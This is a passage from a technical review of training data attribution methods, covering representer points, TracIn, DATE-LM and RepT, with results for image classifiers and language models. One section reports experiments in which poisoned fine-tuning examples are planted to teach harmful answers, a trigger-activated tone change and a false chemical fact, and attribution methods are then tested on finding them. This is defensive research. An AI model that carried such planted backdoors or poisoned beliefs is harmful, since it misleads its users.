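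Sparsity is a likely reason for DualView's lower score. A mark makes an image very easy to classify, so a marked training image will often be far outside the margin, where its weight is zero. The explanation then omits the images from which the network learned its shortcut.

Results in the DualXDA paper for different values of $C$ fit this account. On digits, DualView failed a similar test at three values of $C$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$, and had a perfect score at $10^{-9}$. At $10^{-9}$, the penalty is so strong that the surrogate's logits are close to zero and every example is inside the margin. Each example then has the same weight, $C$, for its own class, so the ranking within a class depends only on feature similarity. DualView passed the test because it was no longer sparse. The same change raised its subclass score on digits from 0.72 to 0.96.

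In the 2025 version, the researchers also tested a larger network, a ResNet-50 trained on animal photographs. They ranked the training images by their average absolute value over the test set and retrained the network on the top or bottom part of the ranking.

| Ranking | Accuracy with only the top 10% | Accuracy with only the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DualView, $C = 10$ | 87.1% | 12.1% |
| Representer points | 72.3% | 86.2% |

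The first column is good evidence that support vectors make a useful small training set. The even more impressive result in the second column may be an artefact. As the researchers kept more of the bottom of the ranking, from 10% to 70% in steps of 10 points, accuracy rose almost in proportion: 12%, 26%, 37%, 51%, 62%, 73%, 84%. Accuracy would rise this way if the retained examples came from only some of the classes. Examples with zero weight are tied, and if the photographs were stored class by class, sorting could leave the ties in that order. On CIFAR-10, keeping the bottom tenth in the same setting gave 70.7% for DualView, slightly worse than the 67.9% for representer points, since lower accuracy is better in this test.

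### How faithful is the support vector machine?

The surrogate can be accurate without behaving like the network. On CIFAR-10, its test accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 86.3% as $C$ varied by a factor of 100 million, while the number of support vectors fell. We therefore cannot use accuracy to determine which of these surrogates, if any, has the right list of examples. Engel and colleagues had the same problem with their kernel surrogates.

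DualView trains its surrogate on the labels instead of the network's predictions. If the network misclassifies a training image, the surrogate is still trained to fit that image's label, and the two models may disagree about the test image being explained. A user should at least check that they predict the same class and that the list of training examples stays much the same when $C$ changes.

Even if the surrogate and the network agree on every predicted class, a short list of weighted examples is not evidence that the network relied on few examples. The hinge loss gives zero weight to examples outside the margin, but those examples still helped to train the network's features.

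## 2022 to 2026: language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. This makes it a classifier with one class for each entry in its vocabulary, and each token position in the training text is one training example. Its last layer turns the features of the current position into one logit per vocabulary entry. In form, the 2018 sum carries over directly. The logit of token $v$ at position $t$ is

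$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_{iv} - p_{iv}}{2\lambda n}\, \mathbf{f}_i^\top \mathbf{f}_t,$$

where $y_{iv}$ is 1 if $v$ came next at training position $i$, and $p_{iv}$ is the probability the model gives it there.

One example is the logit of "Paris" after "The capital of France is". If "Paris" follows one training position in 100,000, a trillion-token text has ten million positions with a positive weight and nearly a trillion with a small negative one. The model may already give "Paris" a probability of 0.95 in a passage that states the fact plainly, which leaves a gap of 0.05, but only 0.01 in an unordered list of cities, which leaves a gap of 0.99. The list then has about twenty times the weight of the passage, so it needs only a twentieth of the similarity to rank as high.

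### Checking the conditions

The representer values add up exactly to the logit only at a stationary point of the loss plus an ℓ2 penalty. Developers usually train a language model on most of its text only once and stop when the computing budget runs out, while the gradient is still well away from zero. If the loss gradient for the last layer's weights is ten times as large as the penalty's gradient and points in the opposite direction, the values add up to ten times the logit.

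The usual optimiser, AdamW, also breaks the formula, and longer training would not fix this. It divides each entry of the loss gradient by the typical size of that entry in recent steps, but applies weight decay without this division. If the last layer has settled, the gradient steps and the decay cancel on average, so each parameter is roughly $-g/(\lambda s)$, where $g$ is its average loss gradient, $s$ is the typical size of its gradient in a single step, and $\lambda$ is the decay. With $\lambda = 0.1$, two parameters with the same $g = -0.01$ but with $s = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ settle at 1 and 0.1. Under an ordinary penalty they would be equal. We can still split the logit exactly among the training examples if we divide each feature's part of the similarity by its $s$, but these scales differ between vocabulary entries and depend on the whole training set.

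Many smaller language models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the logits. The loss gradient for this matrix therefore has two parts, one from the output use and one from the input use. Suppose one parameter of the matrix equals 1 at a stationary point, where the penalty has a gradient of 0.4 and the output and input parts of the loss gradient are $-0.3$ and $-0.1$. For a feature value of 1, the 2018 values add up to $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, although the logit is 1. The remaining 0.25 comes from places where the token appeared in the input, and it is not a weight times a similarity of last-layer features.

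Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples involves little data and allows several training passes, which should make the last-layer sum easier to apply. However, most fine-tuning in the attribution literature uses LoRA, which trains small added matrices and usually leaves the output matrix frozen. When that matrix is frozen, the fine-tuning examples contribute nothing to the last layer's weights. They change the output only through the features, which the last-layer sum takes as given.

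Refitting a copy of the last layer with a penalty would restore the exact sum over training positions, but only for the copy. A support vector machine, as in DualXDA, would probably not give a short list of positions. The same few words can precede many different tokens, so no last layer can separate the classes, and a large part of the positions would stay inside the margin and therefore in the list.

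### A sum over training steps

Like the path sum for a whole network, an exact sum for a single linear layer needs only a record of training. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, apply a result from the 1960s to the layers of deep networks. Each step of gradient descent adds to the layer's matrix the product of an error signal $e_s$ and the input $x_s$ that the layer received. Here $e_s$ is the negative slope of the loss with respect to the layer's output, times the step size. If training starts from the matrix $W_0$, the output for a new input $x$ is

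$$W_0 x + \sum_{s} e_s\, (x_s^\top x).$$

This is again a sum of weights times similarities, with one term for each use of a training example. The similarity is between the example's features when the network trained on it and the test input's current features. The same example can therefore appear several times with different features.

Weight decay shrinks the older terms in the last layer's sum. Suppose a model trains on a trillion tokens in 250,000 steps, with a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. Decay shrinks the layer's weight matrix by 0.003% at each step, so only about 0.06% of the first step's contribution remains at the end. The earliest training text therefore adds almost nothing to the sum, though it may have done much to form the features.

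Irie and colleagues tried this on a small recurrent language model trained on Wikipedia articles. For a sentence about the role of an ironclad warship, the three most similar training passages all came from articles on warships and had a similar sentence structure. A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with the same structure was not among the top passages. The decomposition is exact, but these plausible lists use only one of its two factors, the similarities. When the researchers weighted the similarities by the size of the other factor, the error signals, in their image experiments, they saw no consistent pattern.

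### Storage

For a trillion positions with 4,096 features at two bytes each, the last-layer features take

$$10^{12} \times 4096 \times 2 \approx 8 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes},$$

or about 8 petabytes. Reading them once at 10 gigabytes per second takes more than nine days, although one reading can serve many test inputs. The alternative is to run the model over the whole text again for each batch of questions, which needs about a third of the computation of the original training. Some models train on more than ten times as much text.

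The sum over training steps needs more storage because it also requires the error signals, which have one entry per vocabulary item. With 100,000 items, they take another 200 petabytes, and they cannot be computed from the finished model. Irie and colleagues therefore kept to small datasets, and they note that their analysis cannot be applied to a model that has already been trained.

Most users never face the storage problem because they don't have access to the training data. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) note in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial services do not disclose it.

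### Cancellation in the last layer

Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, who helped develop representer point selection, later argued against relying on the last layer for text. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) attribute the last layer's weakness to what they call cancellation. If one training example pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 0.9, the parameter moves by only 0.1, yet both examples get large scores. Their cancellation ratio divides the total size of the pushes by the distance the parameters moved, which here gives $1.9/0.1 = 19$.

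They measured the ratio in a small convolutional network that sorts news articles by topic. Its 102 bias parameters had a ratio of 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights. Leaving the biases out of the TracIn scores nearly doubled the effect of removing the top-ranked articles. Among the weights, the ratio rose from 1,863 in the first layer to 2,966 in the last. Removing the articles ranked highest using the first layer lowered the correct class's score by 0.077, compared with 0.016 using the last layer.

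The researchers therefore apply TracIn to the word embeddings, the table that turns each input word into a vector. A text has a non-zero gradient only for the words it contains, so the inner product of two texts' gradients is a sum over the words they share. This makes the calculation feasible for a table with millions of parameters.

The score depends on context as well as shared words, because the gradients pass back through every layer. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the word "not" contributed 0.34 to the similarity between two examples that had the same label and used the word to deny liking something. It contributed $-0.12$ for a pair with opposite labels and $-0.05$ for a pair in which one sentence used "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common can still get a score, because the model adds the same start and end markers to every input.

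The main test measured how much the score of the correct class changed when the model was retrained without the 10 to 100 highest-ranked of its 50,000 training texts. The change was averaged over ten retraining runs for each number of texts removed.

| Task and model | Representer points | Influence function, last layer | TracIn, last layer | Shared words | TracIn, word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
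| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.013 | −0.067 | −0.100 |
| News topics, BERT | −0.016 | −0.018 | −0.021 | −0.090 | −0.166 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | −0.004 | −0.011 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.030 |

On the two BERT tasks, word embeddings gave a fall about eight to twelve times as large as any last-layer method. The "shared words" column is the strongest evidence against the last layer. That method keeps the slopes of the loss but replaces feature similarity with a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight, and it still did far better than the last-layer methods. The RoBERTa row is much weaker evidence because its standard deviations are between 0.014 and 0.027.

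In a separate test on 40 misclassified comments, removing 50 training comments chosen through the word embeddings corrected the mistake 73% of the time. Removing those chosen by the last-layer influence function corrected it 33% of the time, only slightly more than the 30% achieved by retraining on the full data.

Cancellation may not be the only cause. On average, 49 of the top 100 training comments under last-layer TracIn were also among the 100 with the steepest loss, but only 22 were among the 100 most similar to the test comment. One training comment was among the top twenty supporters or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. Sui and colleagues had found the same fault in representer points, and it would occur even without cancellation.

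Yeh and colleagues tested only classifiers, and they warn that their results may not hold for models that generate text.

### Is the first layer really better?

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, repeated the comparison on larger models, up to Mistral 7B. They added wrong labels to eight standard text tasks, removed the 30% of training examples that a given layer ranked as most harmful, and retrained. The word embeddings did have the least cancellation, but a layer's cancellation correlated only weakly with how well the retrained model performed (between $-0.4$ and $0.3$). In the larger models, early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results.

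The final classification layer again did badly when the researchers averaged its scores over many validation examples. On Mistral, the best layers beat the worst by 10% to 15%, and the worst was usually the final layer. The researchers then replaced averaging with voting. For each validation example, they ranked the training examples and gave the most votes to the one that looked most harmful. With TracIn, the final layer rose from 12th to 1st place on Mistral and from 10th to 2nd on RoBERTa.

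Voting keeps the order of the scores but discards their size. It improves the last layer's results, which suggests that a few very large scores had been obscuring useful information. This fits the earlier findings about badly fitted examples. It does not settle the dispute with Yeh and colleagues, because they looked for the examples behind a single prediction, while this test measures how well a method finds examples that harm the model overall. On Llama-3.2 1B, when the scores were averaged, no layer or method beat removing examples at random.

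### A benchmark without a winner

Retraining tests take so much compute for language models that researchers often measure whether a ranking of training examples is useful for some task instead. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of three such tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples, and tracing a stated fact to the training text that supports it. The methods it compares include the similarity of hidden states, the vectors a language model computes at each position, but not representer points. This similarity is close to the one in the representer sum, without the training weight.

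When used to choose pretraining data, every method improved a one-billion-parameter model by about one percentage point or less over random selection. At the later of two training stages, the best method was a classifier that rates how educational a document is without using the model being trained. Comparing gradients took eleven times as much computation as random selection and did no better than a standard keyword search.

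The safety task mixes fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless set also contains unsafe requests that the assistant refuses. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for Llama-3.1 8B. A perfect ranking scores 1. WildGuard is a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. LESS compares gradients after rescaling them as the Adam optimiser does.

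| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Inner product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Using hidden states to identify the unsafe conversations worked almost perfectly until similar-looking safe ones were added to the data. The hidden states evidently reflected the subject or style of the request, and only partly how the assistant responded.

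To test fact tracing, the benchmark replaces names in the supporting texts, for example "Microsoft" with "Google", so that a method cannot succeed just by matching words. On the same 8B model, hidden-state similarity and the cosine of gradients each retrieved 63% of the supporting texts in their top 50 results, compared with 31% for keyword search and 23% for the inner product of gradients. On the much smaller Pythia 1B, gradient methods retrieved up to 50%, compared with 38% for hidden-state similarity.

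The best method depends on the task and the model, and simple methods are often competitive. The only consistent pattern is that cosines did better than inner products, as Hanawa and colleagues had found for smaller networks. This is a problem for the representer sum, which is exact only with inner products.

### Matching hidden states and their gradients

Representation gradient tracing (RepT), from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), combines the two kinds of information. It describes each example by two vectors from one layer of the model. The first is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The gradient indicates how that state would have to change to make the response more likely. RepT concatenates the two vectors and ranks the training examples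 by the cosine similarity between their combined vectors and the test example's.

RepT joins two vectors, which adds their similarities, whereas a last-layer gradient multiplies them. Suppose a training example has almost the same context as the test input, with a cosine of 0.9 between their hidden states, but an unrelated error, with a cosine of 0. Multiplying gives zero, while RepT gives 0.45 if the two parts have equal length, so the example can still rank high. RepT does not rescale the parts, so the longer one counts for more. Its scores do not add up to any output, and they are not a training weight times a similarity.

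The tests check whether RepT can trace a model's misbehavior to bad examples planted in its fine-tuning data. In one, 250 of 5,000 training examples taught Llama-2 7B to give harmful answers. On average, 99.6% of RepT's 100 top-ranked examples were planted, compared with 42.5% for LESS, the best competing method. In another, the planted examples taught the model to change its tone when a prompt began with a short trigger. RepT found them almost perfectly, while no competing method got above 9% in its top 100, where random selection would get 5%. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples taught the model that the chemical symbol for silver is Na. RepT's top 100 contained 94% of them, compared with 39% for the best competing method.

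RepT stores about 14 kilobytes per training example for a 7B model. A billion documents would need 14 terabytes, less than the 8 petabytes needed for the last-layer sum, because RepT keeps one vector per document instead of one per token.

The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because the planted examples differ obviously from the ordinary instructions around them. In the *DATE-LM* safety task, hidden states alone did almost as well until refusals were added to the data, and the harmful-answer test here contains no refusals. The silver test is more demanding. Li and colleagues also report that hidden states and gradients together did better than either alone, so RepT does more than search for similar prompts.

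*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores nothing for each training example. The method briefly trains the model towards and away from a generated text and measures how the loss on each training text changes. For one small step, this change is proportional to the inner product of the two texts' gradients, so the method approximates the quantity that TracIn computes at a single checkpoint.

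Of all these methods, only two divide an output exactly:

| Method | What a score consists of | Do the scores add up to an output? |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer representer values | Weight times similarity of features | Yes, at a stationary point with an ℓ2 penalty |
| Sum over training steps | Error signal times similarity of layer inputs | Yes, together with the initial layer's output |
| TracIn on word embeddings | Slopes of both losses times similarity of output gradients | No |
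| Similarity of hidden states | Similarity alone | No |
| RepT | One cosine for hidden states and gradients together | No |

### Different methods, different documents

Researchers might replace one training data attribution method with another that needs less compute if both do equally well on a benchmark. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether such methods also rank the same documents highly. It compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five datasets, with 1,000 documents each. Methods based on gradients agreed very little with methods based on hidden states, across models of different sizes and families.

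They also tested how often one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only methods of the same kind consistently reached 75%. Between different kinds, the only pairs above 65% were word overlap and text-embedding models, neither of which uses the model being explained.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with similar benchmark results may agree on such pairs even when their full rankings correlate weakly. But their test fits a separate model for each test input, and that model can reverse the direction of the scores, so a method that ranked every document in the opposite order would count as perfectly predictable. Apart from direction, Kendall's rank correlation already measures agreement on pairs. The test therefore gives little reason to treat two methods as interchangeable when their rankings do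 not correlate, and replacing gradients with a search over hidden states would probably turn up different documents.
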